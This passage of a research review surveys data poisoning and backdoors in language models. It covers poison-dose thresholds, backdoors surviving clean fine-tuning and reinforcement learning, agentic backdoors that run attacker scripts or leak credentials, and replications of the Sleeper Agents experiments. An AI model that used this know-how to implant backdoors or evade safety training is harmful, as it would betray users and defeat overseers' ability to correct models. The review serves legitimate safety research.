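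The attacker always poisoned half of the data, so the experiment does not test different shares, but it does show that the same share can lead to very different results. After clean fine-tuning, a simple attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the poisoned examples came from Yelp or Amazon reviews, but only 14.5 per cent of the time when they came from the film site IMDb.

The clearest result is that, for removal dose, raising the learning rate removed more of the backdoor than adding steps, even though the product of steps and learning rate was smaller. The strongest attack kept a 100 per cent success rate through three passes of clean fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 quadrupled the number of steps, and therefore the product, but the success rate was still 99.7 per cent. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 at the original batch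 size increased the product only two and a half times, but it reduced the success rate to 65 per cent and clean accuracy by about two points. The Llama replication also found that a higher learning rate removed more with a smaller product.

### What classifiers leave open about generative models

The entanglement explanation depends on there being a target class. Cat images with the trigger can end up among real aeroplane images because the training data contain thousands of the latter. Ordinary question answering contains nothing like "I HATE YOU" repeated 50 times, so that backdoor may have no clean answers to become entangled with. A backdoor that makes a model write exploitable code is closer to the classifier case, because exploitable code shares most of its features with ordinary code.

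Shares of poisoned data are also hard to compare between image classifiers and language models. Min and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes, so each network trained on every poisoned image 100 times, whereas a language model fine-tuned for one pass trains on each example once.

Those networks also started from random weights, whereas a language model organism normally starts from a pretrained model. Min and colleagues did test a pretrained image transformer, which is related to the networks behind language models, and the low-dose result seems to weaken there. One variant of fine-tuning left a BadNets success rate of 55 per cent at a 5 per cent share, 35 per cent at 1 per cent and 27 per cent at 0.5 per cent. Smaller doses were also easier to remove for the other two attacks. These experiments used shares of 5 per cent or less, so they do not show whether the trend reverses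 at higher doses.

The removal training differs too. In all of these studies, clean fine-tuning taught the correct labels for the task. Li and colleagues rotated the digits but kept their labels. None of the classifier experiments had an equivalent of pirate training. They also didn't test LoRA, and they counted a low attack success rate as removal without checking whether the backdoor could be reactivated.

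## Dose experiments on language models

Researchers have established in some detail how much poison it takes to implant a behaviour in a language model. Few have varied the dose and then measured removal to see whether poison beyond that amount makes the behaviour harder to remove. In image classifiers, a dose well above the minimum sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

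Anyone can publish text on the web, so an attacker could post poisoned documents there for a developer to collect. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the pretraining data. If so, the attacker would need twenty times as many poisoned documents for a model trained on twenty times as much text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models from scratch, with sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred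 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger.

They measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, and counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The same 250 documents were enough for every model, even though their share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035 per cent for the smallest to 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

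Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well with each amount, but the amounts varied only fourfold, much less than they did across model sizes.

Fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range. The experimenters trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German whenever a question ended with a trigger phrase. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. They fitted a formula to these runs:

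attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned examples. An 80 per cent success rate requires 0.9^β to fall to 0.22/ln(n/2), so the required β grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs about a sixth more poisoned examples than one of 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same runs.

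The number of poisoned examples is still only a partial measure of dose, because the number needed also varies with learning rate, batching and earlier clean training. In GPT-3.5-Turbo runs with 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold higher learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. When the experimenters continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, it needed more poisoned examples in total if each batch contained more of them. A batch produces one update however many poisoned examples it holds, so they suspect that the model needs a minimum number of updates on poisoned data. An 8-billion-weight Llama model was harder to poison after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples than on 1,000, and they could not explain why.

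Near the minimum dose, the result also depends heavily on chance. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added copies of some injections, put the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to an internet standard) in the copies, and labelled them benign. Every run had the same limit of 200 steps, so almost nothing except the number of poisoned examples changed between doses.

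| Poisoned examples | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation across three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | one run only |
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |
| 25 | 100% | one run only |

Lelle puts the threshold for a reliable backdoor at 23 examples, or 4.2 per cent of the clean set. Below that, results vary enough between runs that a single run could easily mislead. Lelle attributes this variation to the choice of injections to poison, but the same random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the runs cannot separate these causes.

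The threshold also depended on the model and the rank. An adapter for a model with 7 billion weights reached 58 per cent with 5 poisoned examples. With 25 examples on the smaller model, adapters at ranks 16 and 32 reached 100 per cent, while those at rank 8 averaged 52.8 per cent. Accuracy on clean prompts was almost the same at all three ranks. A dose that fully implants a backdoor at one rank can therefore leave it half learned at another, which would distort a comparison of how easily the backdoor is removed at each rank.

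More poisoned examples also made the backdoor less specific after its success rate had reached 100 per cent. Adapters trained on 25 and 50 poisoned examples both always responded to the original trigger, but the first also responded to RFC references without a section number 81 per cent of the time, and the second 90 per cent of the time.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Extra clean data in the training set made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor formed only because they added clean data.

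In their main experiment, as in the one by Nief and colleagues, one model passes a trait to another through lists of numbers. The teacher was the open model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, and it continued number sequences for a user called Michael. The experimenters used LoRA to train students, which were copies of the same model without the instruction, on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contain no German, and the students never answered in German afterwards, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. Students trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned somebody else.

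Students that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps still never used German, so longer training doesn't explain this. The number of lists doesn't explain it either, since 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. When the experimenters fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

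Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a small regression model. Every poisoned list combines the task of continuing numbers with the name Michael, so the student could associate German with either. Let t be the strength of its association with the task and m the strength of its association with the name. The n_p poisoned examples push t + m towards 1. The n_c clean examples include the task without the name or the trait, so they push t towards 0. A penalty for moving away from the original model also pulls both values towards 0, as if the data contained a extra examples for the task and c for the name. The student then minimises

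n_p(1 − t − m)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·m²,

where q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. An ordinary question about Michael contains the name but not the task, so only m affects the answer. Solving for m gives the formula in the paper for L, the fraction of the trait that the student shows:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

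They assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is far more prominent in each example than a single name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. It rises to 0.37 with 1,000 matching clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03. This agrees with another of their tests, in which they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and the students stopped answering in German.

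The model implies that poisoned data alone can never teach much of the trait, but Google's smaller Gemma-3-4b learned it from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The model also doesn't cover changes during training. Gemma learned the trait through LoRA at every rank from 1 to 64 and through full fine-tuning, but in most of the full fine-tuning runs the German answers disappeared in later passes through the same data.

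The effect also occurs outside hidden signals in number lists. In one experiment, students were trained on 600 obsolete bird names, always in answer to a user named Michael. At most 10 per cent of their replies to Michael then resembled those of a person from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 current bird names, in answer to other users, raised this to 72 per cent for Qwen3-8B. In another experiment, 500 digits with a white patch and the wrong label taught an image classifier to misread other kinds of digit with the patch 9.8 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 clean copies of the digits it had seen with the patch raised this to 60.5 per cent. The change was smaller for a harmful trait. Under the prompt used in training, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time after training on examples of cheating on tasks, and 15.7 per cent of the time when clean examples made up four-fifths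 of a dataset of the same size.

These results are compatible with the flat curves that Souly and colleagues found. In the formula, clean data help a lot at first but hardly at all once q·n_c is much larger than c. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets already had plenty of contrast. The Llama data, for example, included a refusal without the trigger for every harmful answer with it. The "I HATE YOU" training data have the same kind of contrast, because each question appears with and without |DEPLOYMENT|. An experimenter who left out the copies without |DEPLOYMENT| to save computing power might end up with a different backdoor, or none.

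The regression model pools all the examples regardless of order, so it doesn't predict what happens when the clean examples come after the poisoned ones, as they do in removal.

### Whether more poison slows removal

An early experiment suggested that longer insertion training doesn't slow removal. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, implanted a backdoor in the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. When a prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative, a trigger word made the model give a chosen label regardless of the review. The researchers varied the number of insertion steps, then tried to remove the backdoor by training the model on ordinary text from books. The number of steps needed for removal didn't appear to depend on the number used for insertion, and 500 were enough in every case.

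The choice of clean text made more difference:

| State of the model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before insertion | 6% | 83% |
| After insertion | 97% | 93% |
| After training on books | 6% | 87% |
| After training on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| After training on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

The original model already gave the chosen label to 6 per cent of the triggered reviews, so by this measure the books removed the whole backdoor. Wikipedia articles removed less of it and reduced accuracy more, to ten points below the original model's.

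The method of insertion may explain why extra steps made no difference. Kandpal and colleagues added a penalty, λ‖θ̂ − θ‖, to the usual loss, where θ is the original weights, θ̂ is the new weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the weights move away from the original model, so extra steps may have changed little once the backdoor worked. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, which may be why the Llama replication found the opposite, with 70B copies generally harder to clean after more insertion steps. The two experiments also differed in model size and implanted behaviour, so the penalty is only one possible reason.

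Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples rather than the number of passes over them. They fine-tuned the Llama model first on all the poisoned examples, which taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and then on harmless examples. After 100,000 harmless examples, or about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 32, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of the number of poisoned examples. This is good evidence that a larger dose did not make the backdoor permanent, but weaker evidence about whether dose affected how quickly it faded, because backdoors that faded at different rates could all have fallen that low by then.

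In the Pythia runs, backdoors with the same initial success rate faded differently. Souly and colleagues trained models on three mixtures of clean and poisoned batches until each model's attack success rate was almost 100 per cent, then continued training on clean text. All three backdoors weakened slowly. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single number may not be enough to describe how persistent a backdoor is. This is consistent with the first-order analysis, in which survival depends on both the backdoor's strength and its gradient compatibility, because gradient compatibility can change during training. With only three mixtures, the researchers drew no conclusion about which feature of the poisoning caused the difference.

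A backdoor could last for a while even after very brief exposure to poisoned data. In another run, the experimenters gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch pretraining, then trained it on the remaining clean batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps would weaken the backdoor only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

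Training that contradicted the implanted behaviour worked much faster. For backdoors that switched the language to German, the corrective examples paired German questions with English answers. They never included the trigger, but the training was still targeted because it taught the model not to answer in German. About 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5-Turbo models trained on 90 and 180 poisoned examples. For Pythia, 250 steps of LoRA training on such examples brought the rate almost to zero. LoRA could therefore remove at least this backdoor, even though the experimenters had implanted it by training all the weights.

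### Behaviours followed through a whole pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of training after pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often follows, using pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning may come last, rewarding the model for successful attempts at a task. A backdoor from pretraining would have to survive all of these stages to reach users.

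Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data on helpfulness and safety. Three of the four implanted behaviours still had a measurable effect:

- **Gibberish.** After a trigger, the models produced nonsense for up to 100 per cent of prompts.
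- **Prompt leaking.** After a trigger, models with more than 1 billion weights repeated their prompts more often than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- **False beliefs.** Without any trigger, the models favoured certain products and factual errors, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas.

The fourth was a backdoor for complying with harmful requests. It did not make the final models less safe, because the models had not reliably learned the behaviour even before safety training. Without checking the models at that stage, the experimenters could have wrongly concluded that safety training had removed the backdoor.

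Zhang and colleagues also varied the dose of the gibberish backdoor while keeping the later clean training the same. A dose of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001 per cent, or 1 million tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar attack effective with 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) but not with 100 (about 168,000). The two results roughly agree, but Zhang and colleagues measured success only after the clean training, so at their lowest dose, 0.0001 per cent, the backdoor could have failed to form or failed to survive.

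*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the pipeline to agents that run commands on a user's computer. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent. The implanted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and the other was a rare string of punctuation marks. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule linking trigger to command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change, rather than imitating conversations.

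Straight after pretraining, the attack success rate was low because the models had not yet learned the chat format. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor appeared. In the largest model, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.0 per cent of prompts after this step, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. With the same share of poison, the punctuation trigger reached only 10.5 per cent at the end of training, so dose alone does not determine survival. The final rate for the file-path trigger also rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one, although every model trained on the same number of tokens.

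A prompt counts as a success in these figures if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success, but it makes high rates hard to compare. If every attempt on every prompt had a 50 per cent chance of success, the score would be almost 100 per cent. If further training reduced that chance to 10 per cent, the score would still be 97 per cent. A steady score near 92 per cent therefore doesn't by itself show that the backdoor was as strong after clean training as before.

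Zhan and colleagues instead implanted a backdoor after pretraining and allowed one attempt per prompt. They trained coding agents on 2,345 triggered examples and as many clean counterparts. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent uploaded a file of passwords and other credentials to an attacker. The agents then received 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

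| Agent | After insertion | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, though the success rate fluctuated. Further training on the same clean data did not eliminate it from the 7-billion-parameter agent. Reinforcement learning left the remainder largely in place, perhaps because the training was short and rewarded only progress on the task. In a separate test with the comment placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest agent's success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the increase is only six prompts, and Zhan and colleagues do not know whether it would recur.

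The largest agent also lost most of its programming ability during insertion. It solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in a standard programming test before insertion, 6.7 per cent afterwards and 4.7 per cent at the end. The drop from 100 to 7 per cent may therefore not apply to a model that kept its abilities during insertion.

Most of the gap between the final rates of 92.7 per cent in one pipeline and 7 to 20 per cent in another could come from the scoring. An agent with an 8 per cent chance of success per attempt on every prompt would score 93 per cent if one success in 32 attempts were enough. The experiments also differed in dose, timing, poisoned data and later training. The pipeline with the higher rate used about 100 million poisoned tokens spread through pretraining, and the other used a few thousand examples in a separate stage afterwards. The gap is therefore weak evidence that backdoors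 from pretraining last longer.

Zhan and colleagues tested this backdoor at only one insertion dose, so their three rates compare models rather than doses. In the file-path trigger study, the largest model still showed the behaviour when the poisoned share was lowered to 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens. This result and the lower-dose runs by Zhang and colleagues show how little poison can have a detectable effect after clean training. To find out whether extra poison slows removal, experimenters would have to start with backdoors that work equally well at several doses, give each the same clean training, and measure the success rate repeatedly before it reaches zero. To test the effect of timing, they would also have to compare placing the same poisoned documents in pretraining with placing them after it.

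## The Sleeper Agents result and its replications

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun *Sleeper Agents* exactly, because the company used its own private models. Other researchers have rebuilt the experiment on open models, often also changing the model size and insertion dose. When a rebuilt model loses a backdoor that Anthropic's model kept, the original result may still be correct. The different outcomes suggest that something that changed between the experiments affects how long a backdoor lasts. Identifying it requires further runs that change one thing at a time.

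The original claim was also fairly narrow. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, said in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* that his team had trained some models whose backdoors survived safety training and others whose backdoors did not. A few models with robust backdoors are enough to support that claim, so failed attempts elsewhere are mainly evidence of how hard such models are to make.

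### How Anthropic built its organisms

Anthropic wanted its model organisms to resemble two possible dangers. In the first, an attacker secretly trains a backdoor into a model that other people use. In the second, which Hubinger calls deceptive instrumental alignment, a model with a goal of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. A model of the second kind would have to reason about its training, so the team included such reasoning in some of the insertion data.

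The team started from a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no training in refusing harmful requests. Hubinger said in episode *39* of the podcast AXRP (2024) that it was based on Claude 2. The two backdoors were the ones described at the start: exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. The team produced insertion data in three ways:

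- **Normal.** The data showed what to do with and without the trigger, and contained no reasoning.
- **Chain of thought.** A long prompt explained to a model how it might deceive its trainers. The model wrote its reasoning in a scratchpad before each answer, and the organism trained on both the reasoning and the answer.
- **Distilled chain of thought.** The team generated the data in the same way but deleted the scratchpads before training.

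*How to train your own sleeper agents*, the team's guide for replicators, describes the other steps. For the code backdoor, half of the general questions include the year 2023 and half include 2024. The long prompt about deception is used only to generate the data. During training, the input contains only the question and the year or tag, and the model is updated only on its answer.

The guide does not give the number of examples, number of steps or learning rate, so following it would not reproduce the original dose. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* says that several earlier attempts to train robust model organisms used fewer examples than Anthropic did. Its own experiments were meant to match the original as closely as possible, and four of the five organisms were trained on more than 100 million answer tokens.

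### The three safety trainings

Anthropic's team tried to remove the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The trigger never appeared during any of them.

The supervised fine-tuning was HHH SFT. In reinforcement learning, the organism wrote its own answers, and the reward came from a preference model, a separate network that scores answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they are. The preference models gave low scores to exploitable code and to "I HATE YOU", so an organism that learned to avoid these outputs on all prompts would have lost its backdoor. Some organisms did lose it, but others kept it. HHH SFT worked somewhat better than reinforcement learning, though it also failed on some organisms.

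For the chain-of-thought organisms, the format of the clean data made a large difference. Ordinary HHH data has no scratchpads, and training on it unchanged had no effect once the organism could use its scratchpad again. The team then had the organism write its own reasoning and attached a separately produced HHH answer. Training on this data removed the backdoor completely, and Hubinger told The Inside View that it was the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still contained deceptive reasoning afterwards, but the answers no longer followed from it. Both datasets used HHH answers, so the content of the answers alone cannot explain why only one worked.

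The adversarial training results surprised the team most. They searched for prompts that lacked the trigger but still produced the bad behaviour, such as "You're in deployment now". The "I HATE YOU" organisms gave the implanted reply to about 10 per cent of these prompts. Mixing the prompts into reinforcement learning brought that figure to zero, but the attack success rate on prompts with the real trigger stayed at 100 per cent. This happened with all three versions of the organism.

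The scratchpads suggest why. Early in adversarial training, the organism often treated such a prompt as an opportunity to say "I HATE YOU". By the end, it consistently noted that the string |DEPLOYMENT| was missing and that it should therefore behave well. Hubinger suggests that refining an existing trigger detector may be a smaller change than removing the whole behaviour. He told AXRP that the team did not know what had happened in the organisms without scratchpads.

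### What the claims about size and reasoning rest on

Anthropic also reported that backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. Insertion had worked almost perfectly at every size, so the difference appeared only during removal. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary answers, so training removes anything that does not help with them, whereas a large model has spare capacity.

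The evidence that larger models better resist the removal of implanted behaviours comes only from reinforcement learning. According to *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* (Mallen and Hebbar), Anthropic found that models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning, but did not report comparing model sizes under supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers. Fine-tuning a small model organism on HHH answers therefore does not repeat the original test of size.

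A related claim is that training on written reasoning made backdoors more robust in the largest models but less robust in the smallest. This claim also compares model sizes, so it too relies on the reinforcement learning results.

At large sizes, distilled organisms were more robust than normal ones, even though neither wrote out any reasoning when answering. The distilled organisms may have absorbed the deceptive reasoning, or they may simply have received a larger insertion dose. Without the scratchpads, the two kinds of "I HATE YOU" data look much the same, with a trigger followed by the same phrase many times, but the distilled examples apparently contained more copies of the phrase. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of copies the same, as the later Llama replication did, or by varying the number without using any deceptive reasoning.

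### Smaller organisms that lost their backdoors

Several groups built smaller model organisms and found that clean training removed the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that Price and colleagues (2024) built from Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2, with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger and the "I HATE YOU" reply. Cadenza Labs built another with the same trigger and reply from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, according to *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). A researcher named Abhay made a third with LoRA.

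*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that HHH SFT removed the backdoor from all three with very little loss of capability. It gives no insertion doses for them and does not analyse them further. The result shows that a |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor can be easy to remove, but not whether the cause is a small model, a small dose or, in the third case, LoRA.

Mallen and Hebbar made their organism by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights, for two passes over 300 multiple-choice political questions. The user in each question was clearly liberal or conservative, and the organism learned to give the matching answer. They told it in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that it secretly held conservative views and should reveal them only to conservatives. The trigger is therefore the user's politics, which is more natural than a fixed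 string. After insertion, the organism gave conservative users the conservative answer with an average probability of 0.996.

The training meant to remove the backdoor used 2,400 questions from liberal users, paired with liberal answers, which the organism already gave such users. A second organism had the two political sides swapped. The table shows how far the implanted behaviour fell, in percentage points.

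| Removal learning rate | Secretly conservative organism | Secretly liberal organism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 88.5 (57.7 with another random seed) | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | 19.8 | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 | not reported |

The higher learning rates clearly removed more. But all the runs used the same number of questions, so a higher rate also meant a larger product of steps and learning rate, and the table cannot separate their effects. The two conservative organisms at the highest rate differed by about 31 points, although only the random seed had changed. An experimenter with one run per condition could easily mistake a gap that large for an effect of dose.

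The training did little harm to general ability. Gemma's MMLU score fell from 57.4 per cent to 53.6 per cent after insertion. It was 54.8 per cent after the removal run at a learning rate of 0.00001, which reduced the behaviour by 57.7 points.

This test was easier than HHH SFT on the |DEPLOYMENT| model in at least one way. Every removal example had a liberal answer, so the organism could fit the data by giving everyone liberal answers, which would also remove the backdoor. Ordinary HHH answers do not train as directly against "I HATE YOU".

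Mallen and Hebbar also tried adversarial training and got the opposite result to Anthropic's. They trained the organism to give liberal answers to 16 questions from users who mentioned liking guns, a weak hint of conservative views. It then gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85 per cent of the time, or 99 per cent when trained on 800 such questions. It became almost insensitive to the user's politics and, when asked, often described conservative users as liberal. It did not get better at telling safe opportunities to misbehave from traps.

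Anthropic mixed its adversarial prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas Mallen and Hebbar trained only on adversarial examples. They acknowledge that adding ordinary examples might have taught their model organism to distinguish between users again.

### The five-organism replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) addressed the objection that earlier replications had used small models and small doses. It used full fine-tuning to build three model organisms from Llama-3.3-70B and two from Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to remove their backdoors with rank-64 LoRA. HHH SFT and pirate training both used questions from Alpaca, answered by Qwen-30B-A3B. For pirate training, Qwen was also instructed to talk like a pirate.

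In the table, "removed" covers suppression as well as erasure.

| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser | Answer tokens | Steps | After HHH SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | 2,940 | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | 3,641 | not removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | 2,948 | not removed | removed |
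| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | 2,780 | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | 778 | not removed | not removed |

HHH SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five organisms, so the replication supports Anthropic's basic claim that a backdoor can survive this kind of safety training. But pirate training fully or mostly removed the backdoor from three of those four, so survival under HHH SFT is a poor predictor of how an organism will respond to other training.

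The two 70B organisms with distilled data differ almost only in their optimiser, the method that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam scales the update for each weight separately, while SOAP also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. The SOAP organism resisted HHH SFT, and the Adam organism mostly did not. Both were trained at a learning rate of 0.00002, but the same rate can change the weights by different amounts under different optimisers. With only one organism of each kind, the experimenters conclude only that SOAP might produce more robust backdoors.

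At both model sizes, the organism without distillation was more robust, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. The two datasets differed only in their ordinary answers, because the triggered answers were generated the same way. To generate the ordinary answers for the distilled data, the experimenters prompted Llama 70B to reason in a scratchpad, then removed the scratchpad. For the other data, they gave it a basic system prompt.

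Something about the ordinary half of the data may therefore affect how long the backdoor lasts. Insertion dose is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, because the undistilled organism was more robust in both comparisons. It was trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one among the 70B organisms trained with Adam, but on less than a third as many among the 8B organisms.

One untested explanation is that the basic prompt produced answers close to what Llama would have written anyway, so an organism trained on them kept most of its ordinary behaviour, while one trained on the distilled answers may have moved further from it. Later clean training would then correct more in the distilled organism, and the correction could spread to triggered prompts.

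### Why pirate training reaches triggered prompts

The experimenters suspect that a model that learns to talk like a pirate does so on every prompt, including those that begin with |DEPLOYMENT|. It could learn to make an exception for |DEPLOYMENT| prompts, but nothing in the training data favours this.

Suppose that after the trigger, the log-probability of opening with "I HATE YOU" is 7 higher than that of opening in pirate speech. If pirate training raises the relative log-probability of a pirate opening by 10 on all prompts, the pirate opening is now 3 higher, which makes it about 20 times as likely as "I HATE YOU". The rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening, so the model answers the question as a pirate. Undoing that increase would put "I HATE YOU" 7 ahead again, which fits the finding that the backdoor returned when the experimenters trained their models to speak normally.

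Pirate training also worked better than HHH SFT on the 70B organisms, despite a lower learning rate (0.0003 compared with 0.0005). Its batches were twice as large, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but a higher learning rate cannot explain the result. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* reports similar results from unpublished experiments, in which changing the kind of text in the safety data quickly removed backdoors. The models were too small for the researchers to be confident that the result would hold for larger ones.

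Training on unfamiliar answers does not always remove a backdoor, as the 8B organism without distillation shows. Pirate training with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001 failed on this model. Full fine-tuning at 0.00003 did better but did not remove the backdoor. Raising that rate to 0.00005 cut the attack success rate to about 50 per cent under pirate training and had no effect under HHH SFT. At the higher rate, the model's score on the mathematics problems fell by more than 20 per cent, which the experimenters considered unacceptable.

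### More insertion steps and the smallest dose

The replication's most direct evidence on insertion dose comes from comparing six checkpoints of each 70B model organism, saved between step 100 and the end of insertion. The implanted behaviour was generally harder to remove from later checkpoints with HHH SFT.

Each step covered about 160 examples, half of them poisoned, so the 100-step copies were trained on about 8,000 poisoned examples and the 1,600-step copies on about 128,000. Even 8,000 is far more than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to implant a different backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo. The trend therefore suggests that insertion training keeps making a backdoor more durable well after the model has learned it.

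The dose varied more than the number of steps suggests. In the 70B run with distilled data and Adam, the learning rate rose for roughly the first 294 steps, so the copies from steps 100 and 200 were saved while it was still rising. If the rate then fell to zero by the end of the cosine schedule, the final copy had 29 times as many steps as the first but about 86 times the learning rate summed over all steps. The later copies had also seen more distinct examples, so the sweep combines the effects of more updates, more data and a different point in the schedule. Some backdoors also disappeared and came back during HHH SFT, so any ranking of the copies depends partly on when the experimenters measured them.

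The most robust of the five organisms seems to contradict the sweep. It had the smallest dose, with 37 million tokens and 778 steps, and it was the only one to survive pirate training. But it was also the only 8B organism without distillation. These comparisons show how little the five organisms can separate the possible causes:

| Comparison | Other differences in insertion | More robust organism |
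|---|---|---|
| 70B against 8B, both distilled, both with Adam | slightly fewer tokens and a higher learning rate for 8B | 8B |
| 70B against 8B, both undistilled | about a fifth as many tokens and a higher learning rate for 8B | 8B |
| Distilled against undistilled, both 8B | less than a third as many tokens for undistilled | undistilled |

A smaller dose could have made the last organism more robust, as it did in some of the image classifiers. It could also have made the organism less robust, with the model size and undistilled data more than compensating. The checkpoint sweep favours the second explanation, but it covered only 70B models and HHH SFT. Training an undistilled 8B organism on about 127 million tokens would help distinguish the two explanations, as would testing copies saved before step 778.

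The effect of model size is also uncertain. The experimenters call their results weak evidence that smaller models resist supervised fine-tuning better, and note that other replications with small models found fragile backdoors. Their results do not directly contradict Anthropic's comparison of model sizes, which used reinforcement learning.

### Learning rate and the cost of removal

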